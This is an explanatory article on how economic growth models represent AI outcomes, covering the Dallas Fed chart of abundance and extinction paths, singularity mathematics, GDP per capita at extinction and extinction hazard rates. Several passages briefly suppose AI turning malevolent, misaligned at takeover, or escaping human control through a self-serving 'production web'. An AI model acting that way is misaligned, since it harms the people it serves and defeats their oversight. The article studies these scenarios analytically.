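# How economic growth models represent AI catastrophe, and what their output paths show

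## A chart of abundance and extinction, and the terms needed to read it

Growth economics is the study of how much an economy produces and why that amount rises over time. Its models tie production to workers, machines and technology, and economists now use them to study how artificial intelligence may affect living standards. Most estimates are of changes in annual growth of a fraction of a percentage point. Some economists also study far more extreme outcomes, in which AI makes production grow explosively or leads to human extinction.

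A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, introduced a wide public to both outcomes, abundance and extinction. Wynne and Derr published it in June 2025 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, and revised the article that November to add links to earlier work. The chart plots US gross domestic product (GDP) per capita from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 along four lines. GDP, the standard measure of output, is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, as the economist Anton Korinek explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. GDP per capita is a year's GDP divided by the number of living people, and is a rough gauge of living standards.

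### Four lines to 2050

The orange line shows US output per person continuing to grow by about 1.9% a year, as it has since 1870, through two world wars and the Great Depression. In Wynne and Derr's account, AI helps keep growth at that rate, as electricity, the combustion engine and the computer did before it. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the line as growth with no AI effect, which is not quite the same. If AI contributed nothing and no other technology took its place, growth might well fall below 1.9%.

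The green line, slightly above the orange one, shows AI adding a little to productivity growth for ten years. Wynne and Derr consider this the more reasonable scenario.

The red and purple lines both assume a technological singularity, by which Wynne and Derr mean that AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable change. In the benign version (red), machines improve ever faster until they can produce everything, and scarcity ends. In the other (purple), machines overtake people in the near future and turn malevolent, and humanity eventually dies out. Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either. Their text has no equation for either line.

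It also gives no date for the extinction. The most detailed description of the purple line comes from a critic, the political scientist Sean Richey, who writes in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines leave the trend right after 2027 and that the extinction line plunges straight to zero. Moneywise also describes a fall to zero. Neither gives the year in which the line reaches zero or any values on the way, so it is unclear from these accounts whether the drop is vertical or takes several years. Wynne and Derr's word "eventually" leaves room for an interval between machines overtaking people and the extinction, during which output could rise, hold steady or fall. The Dallas article gives no reason for output to slope downward before it reaches zero, so any such reason has to come from actual models of catastrophe.

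### Compound growth and the size of the modest boost

Growth compounds, meaning each year's increase applies to a total that includes earlier increases. At 1.9% a year, output per person grows over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050 by a factor of 1.019^26, or about 1.63. It doubles in about 37 years. Growth that looks unremarkable from one decade to the next has transformed how people live, because the same rate over the 154 years from 1870 to 2024 gives an eighteenfold increase.

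For the green line, Wynne and Derr add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. This is the low end of a range from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, who estimated a boost of 0.3 to 3.0 points a year over the ten years after widespread adoption, with a median estimate of 1.5. Productivity is output per worker or per hour of work, so output per person gets the same boost only if the share of people working and their hours stay the same. The compounded figures below assume that they do, and that growth returns to 1.9% after the ten years.

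| Growth rate during the ten boosted years | Output per person in 2050 (2024 = 100) | Gap above the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (trend, no extra boost) | 163 | none |
| 2.1% (the figure in press accounts) | 166 | 2% |
| 2.2% (trend plus 0.3 points) | 168 | 3% |
| 3.4% (trend plus Goldman's median) | 189 | 16% |
| 4.9% (trend plus Goldman's maximum) | 218 | 34% |

The second and third rows reflect differing reports of the chart. In *Who's right about AI*, the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill puts the boosted trend at 2.1% for ten years. Richey describes the chart's green line as an uptick of 0.2%. Moneywise gives both 2.1% and 0.3 points in the same sentence, although adding 0.3 points to the 1.9% trend gives 2.2%. Rounding does not explain the mismatch, since any trend that rounds to 1.9% comes to at least 2.15% once 0.3 points are added. The chart probably shows a boost of 0.2 points,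 while the text gives 0.3.

Moneywise also puts the gain at roughly $2,900 per American per year by 2050, but that sum is consistent with either figure. A boost of 0.2 points yields about that much from a starting level near $90,000 a head, roughly today's figure in current dollars. A boost of 0.3 points yields it from a starting level near $60,000, which would be plausible in the prices of an earlier year. Wynne and Derr mention only a few thousand dollars. Their written figure of 0.3 points seems the better one to use, and the German development bank KfW (2026) uses it in its comparison of estimates. The choice between the two figures does not affect the argument about extreme futures.

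The choice of Goldman's minimum matters more. Moneywise points out that the chart has only one realistic line, so it leaves out the rest of the range. At the top of that range, Americans would be a third richer than the trend by 2050, as the table shows. Other estimates vary even more. In KfW's comparison, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, expects AI to add just 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth, enough to make GDP 1% higher by 2036. Wachter cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.7 percentage points in total over ten years, but derives a far larger estimate from the amount companies are investing in AI. If the last dollar invested just breaks even, as Wachter assumes, productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term. This method treats investors' beliefs as evidence, so if investors are overoptimistic, the estimate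 will be too high.

### Where AI enters production

To see what could bend the green line into the red one, it helps to have the equation at the centre of most growth models, the production function. This is a rule that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common form is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour (the hours that people work) and A is technology, meaning how much the economy gets out of a given amount of capital and labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and economists often set it near one third. It is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%.

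If an economy doubles both its machines and its workers, output doubles and output per person stays the same. If it doubles only the machines, and α is one third, output rises by about 26%. The next doubling adds another 26% but requires twice as many new machines. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it happens because a fixed number of workers can make use of only so much equipment. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from A, which agrees with Wynne and Derr's remark that productivity growth has been the most important single source of the historical trend.

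AI can enter this equation in more than one place, and the results depend heavily on where. If AI is a tool that helps people at work, it raises A. Wynne and Derr distinguish a one-time rise in the level of productivity from a lasting rise in its growth rate. The green line lies between the two. Growth is 0.3 percentage points faster for ten years and then returns to normal, so the economy stays about 3% larger than it would have been. If the faster growth had lasted until 2050, the gap would be about 8%.

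AI could also stand in for the workers. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, put the idea this way at a Stanford seminar that Thornhill attended or followed for his column: "AI effectively turns labour into a type of capital." If that happened for every kind of work (a technology that economists call transformative AI), machines would never run short of people to operate them. Diminishing returns would vanish, and the equation would shrink to

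Y = A · K

Capital then grows each year by the share of output that the economy saves and invests, minus the capital that wears out. For example, an economy might produce yearly output worth half its capital, invest 30% of that output, and lose 5% of its capital to wear. Investment adds 15% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows at 10% a year, which multiplies output by 12 over 26 years. This growth is very fast by historical standards, but its rate is constant.

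RAND, the American research organisation, has simulated something similar. It compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI is autonomous and can replace them completely, and finds that GDP grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the autonomous world. The median difference is 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast simulations pull the average up. If growth stayed 3.8 points above the 1.9% trend until 2050, output per person would rise about fourfold. RAND's analysts assume throughout that the advanced AI is safe, aligned with human aims and successfully deployed, conditions they call unproven. Their figure is therefore an upper bound on the gains and excludes the possibility of catastrophe.

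Finally, AI might do research. Wynne and Derr mention work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that researchers in many fields have become less productive, in that new ideas are harder to find. AI that made them easier to find could reverse this, and Wynne and Derr cite the 2024 Nobel Prize for AI-based prediction of protein structures and Google's "AI co-scientist" as early signs. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr makes a similar point in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He sees AI as a possible "invention in the method of invention" and expects the greater economic benefits to come from this, though slowly. Unlike assistance and substitution, research by machines can make the growth rate itself climb, because more output pays for more machine researchers, they raise A, and the higher A raises output again.

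The purple line corresponds to the opposite change, in which L falls to zero. In the first equation, labour multiplies everything else, so there is no output without people. In the second, machines could go on producing with nobody alive, though it is unclear what output "per person" would then mean.

### Exponential growth and a finite-time singularity

People use "exponential" loosely for anything that rises steeply. In mathematics it means growth at a constant proportional rate. Write y for output per person as a multiple of its starting level and g for the growth rate. Exponential growth is then

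dy/dt = g · y, with the solution y = e^(g·t)

However large g is, y is finite at every date. This is true even of an economy that grows at 15% a year and so doubles every five years.

Now let the growth rate rise with output. If it starts at g₀ and is proportional to y raised to some power b greater than zero, the equation becomes

dy/dt = g₀ · y^(1+b)

To solve it, divide both sides by y^(1+b) and add up the changes from the starting date, when y = 1. The result is

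y = (1 − b · g₀ · t)^(−1/b)

As t approaches 1/(b·g₀), the expression in brackets approaches zero, and since the exponent is negative, y goes to infinity. This is a mathematical singularity, meaning that a value becomes infinite at a finite date. When b = 1, for example, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. From a starting rate of 1.9%, the first doubling takes about 26 years, the next 13, then 6.6, then 3.3. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 53 years.

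| Years from the start | Output at a constant 1.9% | Output when the rate rises with output (b = 1) | Growth rate by then (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.8% |
| 40 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 2.6 | 20 | 38% |
| 52 | 2.7 | 83 | 158% |

If this path were drawn from 2024 to 2050, the period the Dallas chart covers, output per person would end at double its starting level instead of 1.6 times. That would look like healthy growth, even though the path reaches infinity around 2077. For the vertical part to fall inside the chart, the feedback has to be much stronger or the starting growth rate much higher. If growth started at 1.9% in 2027 and output reached infinity in 2050, b would have to be about 2.3, which means that every doubling of output raises the growth rate nearly fivefold. Wynne and Derr do not say what they assumed for the red line, and readers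 cannot infer it from the word "singularity".

A rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity, either. If the rate rose by one percentage point every year, regardless of output, output would outpace any exponential but remain finite at every date. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, on the ideas of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the term, connects the approach to the singularity with an increase in the growth of income growth, which is acceleration. Output reaches infinity at a definite date only if the feedback from output to growth is also strong enough, as it is in the equation above for any b greater than zero.

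History gives some evidence that economic growth can accelerate, but also shows that the acceleration can stop. *The scary, scary singularity*, a blog essay by McDonald that builds on an earlier one by Scott Alexander, lists how long the world economy took to double. Starting in 1600, it took about 210 years, then 70, 40, 35 and, by the mid-1960s, 15. McDonald gives population growth as one of the main causes, since more people meant more workers. The earlier figures rest on thin data, but the trend is hardly in doubt. Anyone who had fitted the equation to these figures in 1965 would have predicted infinite output within a few decades. Instead, the doubling times stopped shrinking. Some people hope, and others fear, that AI would restart the feedback that population growth once provided, because machines could multiply as fast as the economy can build them.

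No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. When a model's output goes to infinity in a given year, the sensible conclusion is that one of its assumptions fails before then, perhaps because energy or materials run short, or because some task proves hard to automate. People also use the word "singularity" for much weaker claims. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he meant AI had begun to speed up science, and that the extreme scenario he cited has US GDP rising from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9% a year, which is very fast for a rich country but far slower than growth that reaches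 infinity in a given year.

### Scenarios, forecasts and the argument over the chart

A scenario is a path that follows from stated assumptions. It carries no probability unless its author attaches one. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and events can show it to be wrong. Wynne and Derr write of scenarios throughout, though they come close to forecasting when they call the green line more reasonable. The distinction blurred as the chart spread. Clark shared the chart, the Financial Times cited it, and Jim Reid, head of macro and thematic research at Deutsche Bank, built a client note around it. In Thornhill's column, the green line appeared as a "central forecast". By July 2026, Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, was referring to the three AI outcomes, including extinction, as "data" that the Dallas Fed had published.

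This drift partly supports Richey's complaint that the extreme lines are "stories with axes". He objects that no model, regression or even spreadsheet lies behind them, and that a central bank lends them undeserved authority. The published text supports his first objection. The second is less fair, because Wynne and Derr wrote under the usual disclaimer that the views are their own, and they dismissed both lines in the paragraph after introducing them. But people who see the chart without the text miss both the disclaimer and the dismissal, and may assume from the precise curves that they were calculated.

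The red line on the Dallas chart has no calculation behind it, though one is possible. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists writing for Anthropic's institute, also present scenarios without claiming to know which will come true, but they run each one through a model that turns a path of AI capabilities into a path for GDP, wages and unemployment. This gives critics specific steps to dispute. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows at 15% a year.

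Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about those steps. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes an exercise in which Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 under explicit assumptions about how capable AI would become. Differences of opinion about capabilities accounted for only a tiny part of the spread in the forecasts. Differences about how given capabilities would affect the economy accounted for about 50 times as much, roughly 16% of the spread. A growth path drawn without saying how AI affects production therefore omits the larger of these two sources of disagreement.

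Reid's objection concerns a future that the chart omits. In his client note, which Moneywise quotes, he describes AI as "a damp squib", with a bubble that bursts or slowly deflates and negligible productivity gains. Rogelberg reports that Reid has since told Bloomberg that a disappointment after such heavy investment could worsen government debts that are already unsustainable in many countries. Barr's own scenarios include this case. Alongside gradual adoption and a "jobless boom", he considers a stall, in which training data, electricity or capital run short and AI raises productivity only slightly and temporarily. He notes an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion in new debt over five years, and he expects the danger in a stall to move from the labour market to the financial system, as it did after the overbuilding of American railways in the 19th century. A line for this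 future would probably lie near the orange one or dip below it for some years.

The omission is a weakness because present evidence fits a disappointment at least as well as it fits either singularity. In February 2026, Barr judged that research so far best fits gradual adoption, but did not rule out the extremes. The following month, Ronnie Walker of Goldman Sachs, cited by Moneywise, still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy, despite gains of about 30% in coding and customer service.

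Thornhill remarks that central banks rarely chart extinction. Wynne and Derr include it because scientists in the field take the possibility seriously enough to call for guidelines on AI development. Moneywise also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. These answers suggest that the possibility is plausible enough to mention, but they concern the long run and cover more than extinction, so the 5% is not the probability that the purple line comes true by 2050.

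A record of American output from 1870 to 2024 also could not contain an extinction, because nobody would have been left to compile it. The smooth trend is good evidence about how economies absorb ordinary inventions, but very little evidence about a technology that might kill its users. This does not make the purple line probable, but it means the case for or against it has to rest on arguments about AI and on models that state how a catastrophe would happen and how it would affect production.

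## What output per person means when people disappear

Output per person is total output, Y, divided by the number of living people, N. If everyone has died and production has stopped, both are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, because any number multiplied by zero gives zero. When a line for GDP per person ends at zero after extinction, whoever drew it chose that value, since the ratio doesn't have one.

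One objection to the extinction line on the Dallas Fed chart is that it slopes the wrong way. If AI causes the extinction, machines will presumably keep producing, perhaps faster and faster, while the number of people shrinks. Output per person would then overtake the benign singularity line and rise without limit until the last person died, after which it would be undefined.

This is correct as arithmetic, if production does continue. But the line can be read as showing human living standards, and the Dallas article supports that reading, since Wynne and Derr write that their scenarios depict "what could happen to living standards". Zero is a natural way to draw a world in which nobody has a standard of living. On that reading, however, the line stops showing GDP per capita at some point, although the axis still carries that label.

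Until the last death, output per person rises if population falls faster than output, and falls if output falls faster. Suppose output is proportional to N^s, where N is population and s is fixed. Output per person is then proportional to N^(s−1). As N approaches zero, this ratio stays constant if s is 1, rises without limit if s is below 1, and falls towards zero if s is above 1. GDP per person can therefore fall to zero, but only if the survivors become steadily poorer as their number falls. If everyone dies on the same day, the series stops at its last ordinary value.

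### One extinction, four quantities

In an imaginary economy of 100 people, machines do all the work and produce $10 million of output a year. People consume $8 million of it, and the rest goes into new machines. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect growth in a fully automated economy to rise towards the growth rate of computing hardware, which has historically been 20 to 30% a year. Based on this, the table uses a growth rate of 20%, and it assumes that ten people die each year while each survivor continues to consume $80,000 a year.

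| Year | People alive | Total output | Output per living person | Human consumption | Human consumption per person alive at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $8.0m | $80,000 |
| 5 | 50 | $24.9m | $498,000 | $4.0m | $40,000 |
| 9 | 10 | $51.6m | $5.2m | $0.8m | $8,000 |
| 10 | 0 | $61.9m | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | $154m | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Total output booms, with no visible sign of the deaths. Output per living person booms even more, partly because the deaths reduce the number of people it is divided by. Human consumption falls to zero, both in total and per person alive at the start. The two consumption paths have the same shape because the starting population is fixed, but the per-person scale lets readers compare consumption with ordinary figures for living standards.

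Consumption per *living* person would be a poor substitute. In this example it stays at $80,000 as long as anyone is alive, so a chart of it would show a flat line and then a gap.

In futures without a catastrophe, dividing by the starting population can show a gain when nobody is better off. If the population grows by half and each person consumes the same as before, the measure rises by 50%. This hardly matters over a few decades in a slowly growing country, but over a century it would be better to divide by the population expected without a catastrophe.

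### When half the people die and the machines survive

Today's economies still need workers, so a loss of population reduces output. The production function introduced earlier, with capital's exponent set at one third, is

Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Suppose half the people die, the share of people who work stays the same, and capital and technology are unharmed. Output is then (1/2)^(2/3), or about 63%, of its former level. Half as many people share it, so output per survivor is 0.63/0.5, or about 1.26 times what it was. Each survivor has twice as many machines and buildings to work with, which raises output per person as much as doubling the capital of the original population would.

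Wages rise by the same 26% if workers keep receiving two thirds of output. The owners of capital lose, because their income from the same machines falls by 37%.

The size of the gain depends on capital's exponent. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses an exponent of 0.4 and calculates that if AI doubled the workforce, GDP would rise by roughly 50%. With the same exponent, a disease that halved the workforce would leave output at 66% of its previous level and raise output per survivor by 32%.

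What else the catastrophe destroys matters more. If half the capital is lost along with half the people, output halves and output per survivor does not change. The gain also disappears if capital survives but A, overall productivity, falls by about 21%. That could easily happen if the dead include the people who knew how to run things.

The equation may be a fair guide to moderate losses, but it gives absurd results as losses approach extinction. If one person in a thousand survives, total output falls to 1% of its old level, but output per survivor is ten times as high. If one in a million survives, it is a hundred times as high. In the United States that would mean about 340 people, each with a million times as much equipment as before and supposedly producing a hundred times as much. In reality they could not keep one power station supplied with parts. The s defined above is two thirds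 here. Because it is below 1, output per person goes to infinity as the population goes to zero, even though production needs people and total output goes to zero.

### The Black Death as a test

The Black Death, which reached Sicily in October 1347, is the best-known case of a huge loss of people with little loss of anything else. It killed between 30 and 50% of the population of Europe and the Middle East within five years, according to a review by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022). An earlier working paper by the same economists puts the loss at 40% for Europe alone. They describe the Black Death as the canonical test, in the literature on pre-industrial growth, of the theory that a collapse in population raises income per head.

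With a loss of 40%, the equation above predicts that total output falls by 29% and output per survivor rises by 19%. The rise should be larger in a farming economy, because the plague also left the land intact. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, study England from 1250 to 1870 with a model that includes land. In their notation, Z is land, and the exponents α and β belong to land and capital:

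Y = A · Z^α · K^β · L^(1−α−β)

The wage W equals what one more unit of labour adds to output:

W = (1−α−β) · A · Z^α · K^β · L^(−α−β)

The exponent on L in the wage equation is negative, so wages rise when the number of workers falls. For example, if the exponents on land and capital add up to one half, losing 40% of workers raises wages by 29%.

The direction of the prediction is right. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a review by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), concludes that wages and income per person rose after a highly disruptive start. Bouscasse and colleagues find that swings in population caused by plague heavily influenced real wages in England, and that productivity there did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade. If they are right, better technology cannot explain why English workers earned more after the plague. But this evidence is not fully independent,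 because they infer productivity from a model that assumes scarce labour raises wages.

The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, partly because patchy records from the 1340s leave the death rate uncertain. If capital and land together earn one third of income, losing 30% of the population raises predicted output per survivor by 13%, and losing 50% raises it by 26%. The predicted gain therefore doubles across the range of mortality estimates.

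Daily wages can also rise without yearly earnings rising, because the number of days people work can change. Bouscasse and colleagues define labour as population multiplied by days worked per year. If daily wages rose by 25% and people responded by working a fifth fewer days, their yearly earnings would stay the same, though they would have more free time.

Economists also disagree about what happened next. In the Malthusian account, higher incomes lead to more births and fewer deaths, and population growth then brings incomes back down. This happened in parts of Europe, but elsewhere the gains lasted. One explanation, which Jedwab and colleagues attribute to Voigtländer and Voth, is that richer people bought more goods made in towns, so towns grew, and the high death rates there kept the population from recovering. In a rival account, in the tradition of Adam Smith, a smaller population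 means smaller markets, less specialisation and lower income. In the 2020 draft of their review, Jedwab and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

The Smithian account probably matters more today than it did in 1350. The benefit of a smaller population comes from inputs that do not shrink with it, such as land, and VoxEU's *How Black Death changed Europe's cities* notes that poor economies rely on these more heavily. That could explain why rises in mortality often still have positive economic effects in poor countries. For a modern economy, the newsletter Slow Boring predicts that a death toll like that of the Black Death would instead leave the world much poorer, because it would break up the complex division of labour on which prosperity depends. This is a commentator's judgement, made without a model. By the calculation above, if half the people died and all the capital survived, productivity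 would have to fall by more than about a fifth to leave the average survivor worse off.

Even where survivors gained, output per living person is a strange measure of the Black Death, because it would count the death of 40% of Europeans as an economic success.

### Whether machines trading with machines add to GDP

The earlier table assumed that output still counts as output after the last person has died. Whether it does depends on the international standard that statisticians use to calculate GDP, the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). A draft of its production chapter, in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), defines production as an activity in which an "institutional unit" uses labour, capital, goods and services to make other goods or services, and takes responsibility for the process. A purely natural process without human involvement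 or direction does not count. Fish farming is therefore production, but the unmanaged breeding of fish in international waters is not.

Another draft chapter, the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, divides institutional units into households, which consist of natural persons, and legal or social entities, such as corporations and governments, whose existence law or society recognises. An institutional unit can own things, sign contracts and be held legally responsible for its decisions.

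While people and their laws exist, a company with no human employees qualifies. Its shareholders ultimately control it, and its output counts towards GDP even if all its customers are other automated companies. Once everyone is dead, there are no households, shareholders or courts. On the most natural reading, there is then no GDP, even if the factories keep running. The chapters were plainly written with human institutions in mind, and the example of the fish suggests that factories running with no human direction would resemble a natural process. Someone could still argue that the machines form a society of their own, which recognises the companies. AI systems also can't replace people in the denominator, because the population in GDP per capita consists of natural persons.

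The period before extinction matters more in practice because statisticians would still be publishing figures. National accounts make little allowance for machines as beneficiaries. Corporations other than the central bank cannot undertake final consumption, which is reserved for households and government units acting on the population's behalf. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes the underlying convention in standard economics that humans are agents who absorb consumption spending and machines are objects that absorb investment spending. He also shows that an economy made up only of machines is feasible in theory.

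A new server farm adds to GDP as investment, while the electricity it uses generally counts as an intermediate input, a cost of producing something else. GDP can therefore mislead in two ways.

Human GDP can fail to reflect rapid growth in an AI economy. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a report on explosive growth, Korinek imagines two trading islands. The humans on one sell oil, and the AIs on the other sell services that improve enormously every year. Those services are only a small part of what the humans buy, and the energy they use grows more expensive, so human GDP rises modestly while the AIs' own measure of GDP nearly doubles each year. If AI raises the price of energy and other scarce resources enough, human GDP may even fall. Korinek considers an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

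GDP can also rise while people consume less. Growiec and Prettner cite a warning by Critch and Russell about a "production web" of companies that operate without human involvement and no longer serve human values. Suppose these companies mostly build machines for one another, and people still own the companies on paper. The machines count as investment in GDP. If investment grows from $2 million to $16 million while human consumption falls from $8 million to $4 million, GDP doubles from $10 million to $20 million.

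Adjusting for prices does not solve this. Growth in real output is roughly an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where σ is a good's share and g with a number is that good's growth rate. If goods for people make up 10% of spending and their quantity halves in a year, they subtract 5 points from growth. If machine-building makes up the other 90% and grows by 30%, it adds 27 points. Measured growth is then about 22%, in a year in which people lost half of everything they consume.

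The formula comes from *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), by Trammell of the research organisation Epoch AI. He uses it to define growth in real consumption, and argues that GDP can mislead even in futures where nobody dies. In one of his examples, the quantity of food grows by 5% a year throughout. At some point someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartet music grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as they would have had otherwise, plus music. Yet as they spend a larger share of their income on music, measured growth falls towards 1%. Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well when comparing countries at one date, or years and centuries in one country's history. He doubts that it does so when comparing possible futures with different technologies, such as those in a chart of AI scenarios.

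Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, warned the US Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income, according to a policy brief by IPSP (2026). A draft chapter of the new United Nations standard for national accounts also includes a warning against using GDP as a direct measure of wellbeing.

### What a catastrophe line should plot

A line meant to show what happens to people should plot total human consumption divided by the number of people alive at the start. This measure is zero at extinction because nobody is left to consume, so it needs no convention for dividing by zero. It also falls if people survive but their resources go to machines. This is the best reading of the purple line on the Dallas chart, and it would make the drop to zero correct. The other lines would then have to plot consumption too, and all would have to start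 from the same level.

Total output is the right quantity for questions about industrial capacity, tax revenue or debt, provided the chart states whether it includes what machines make for other machines. A historian or planner studying how survivors live after a disaster needs consumption per living person, plotted only until the last person dies, with the number of survivors beside it.

Perhaps none of the four measures is ideal for showing how fast a machine economy expands. Trammell suggests energy use as an index of how quickly a civilisation is using up the resources within its reach, and this could in principle still be measured with nobody alive. GDP per living person is the least suitable measure for an extinction line, since it can rise sharply while people are dying and is undefined once everyone is dead.

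## Extinction as a yearly risk: single histories and averaged paths

Most growth models that allow for extinction include a yearly risk that everyone dies, with no consumption counted afterwards. Until then, output still depends on capital, labour and technology, and it grows at its usual rate even if the risk rises. Each possible future is therefore a path of growth that stops at some date. A gradual decline appears only in the average over many such futures.

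### Hazard rate and survival probability

The hazard rate, m, is the risk of extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. If m is 10% a year, roughly a tenth of possible futures end in the first year, and roughly a tenth of the rest end in the second.

To find the chance of surviving until date t, divide the time into short intervals of length dt. The chance of surviving one interval is 1 − m·dt, and the chance of surviving all of them is the product of these terms. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

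M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

M is the survival probability. The integral is the cumulative hazard, which is the area under a graph of m up to date t. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month that lasts for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. In reverse, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. (Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not mean extinction, but the arithmetic is the same.)

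Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. If the hazard stays above any fixed positive level, however low, extinction is eventually certain, though it can take a very long time. They cite an estimate that natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, carry a risk below one in 870,000 a year. Under a constant hazard m, the expected lifespan is 1/m, so natural risks alone would leave humanity at least 870,000 years on average, and models of the coming decades can safely ignore them.

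### When an average of growing histories falls

Write y(t) for output in a history that has survived to date t, as a multiple of its starting level, and count output as zero once everyone is dead. The expected path is then

E(t) = M(t) · y(t)

An average needs a value for every history, including those that have ended, so output per living person would not work here.

The probability of survival falls at the hazard rate m, and output grows at the rate g until extinction, so expected output grows at the rate g − m. Expected output falls when m exceeds g, or equivalently, when the chance of surviving long enough for output to double is less than one half.

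The simplest case is a one-off risk, in which everyone dies at the start with probability p and otherwise the danger is over. Growiec and Prettner use this form for an AI that is misaligned from the moment it takes over. Expected output drops at once by the fraction p, then grows at the same rate as output in the history where people survive. With a 20% risk and growth of 10% a year, expected output returns to its old level in just over two years. At the 1.9% trend rate, it takes about twelve years.

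If the growth rate g and the yearly extinction hazard m are constant, g − m is also constant, so the expected path either always rises or always falls. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers hazards of 1% and 2% a year, which he describes as completely made up, alongside AI-driven growth of 10%. With these numbers, the expected path would grow at 9% or 8% a year.

His own model has no such path, because he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption is constant afterwards. The model's years measure how intensively society uses the AI. At a hazard of 1% per year, forty years raise consumption 55-fold and leave a 67% chance of survival, since e^(−0.4) is 0.67. A plot of consumption against calendar time would show a single jump, up if humanity survives and down to zero if it doesn't.

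Average output can also rise when extinction is almost certain. Suppose output grows at 10% a year and the extinction hazard is 5% a year. After 40 years only 13.5% of histories survive, but output in those is 54.6 times its starting level, so the average across all histories, counting extinct ones as zero, is 7.4 times the starting level. A chart of the average would show steady growth, even though half of all histories end by year 14.

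### A hazard that rises with consumption

For the average to rise and then bend down, the hazard has to start below the growth rate and later overtake it. This happens if growth itself makes the world more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner study an AI that runs the economy and underestimates the side effects of growth, so that nobody takes measures against them. They start from an earlier formula in which the hazard is proportional to a power of consumption:

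m = m₀ · C^ε

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and ε measures how strongly the hazard responds to C. If consumption grows exponentially, so does the hazard. For example, with growth of 10%, an initial hazard of 0.1% and ε equal to 1, the expected path peaks at 37 times its starting level in year 46, when the hazard reaches 10%. By year 65, the path is below its starting level.

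For their calculations Growiec and Prettner choose two milder forms. In the logarithmic one,

m = ε · log C

so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, log C equals g·t, and the hazard rises along a straight line, m = ε·g·t. The other form has an upper limit:

m = m_max · (1 − e^(−ζ(C−1)))

The parameter ζ determines how quickly the hazard approaches its limit, m_max. At Growiec and Prettner's value of 0.00005, the hazard reaches half its limit only when consumption is almost 14,000 times the survival minimum. An economy that started at the minimum and grew at 30% a year would reach that level in about 32 years. The hazard would be negligible for the first two decades, then climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its limit in about ten years. The expected path turns down only if m_max is higher than the growth rate. If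 m_max is lower, the average never declines, even though extinction is still certain eventually.

The table uses the logarithmic form with g = 10% and ε = 0.05, so m = 0.05·g·t. The value of ε is illustrative and high enough to make the turn visible within a few decades.

| Year | Hazard rate | Output in a surviving history | Survival probability | Expected path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
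| 10 | 5% | 2.7 | 78% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 7.4 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 15% | 20.1 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 40 | 20% | 54.6 | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25% | 148 | 0.2% | 0.3 |

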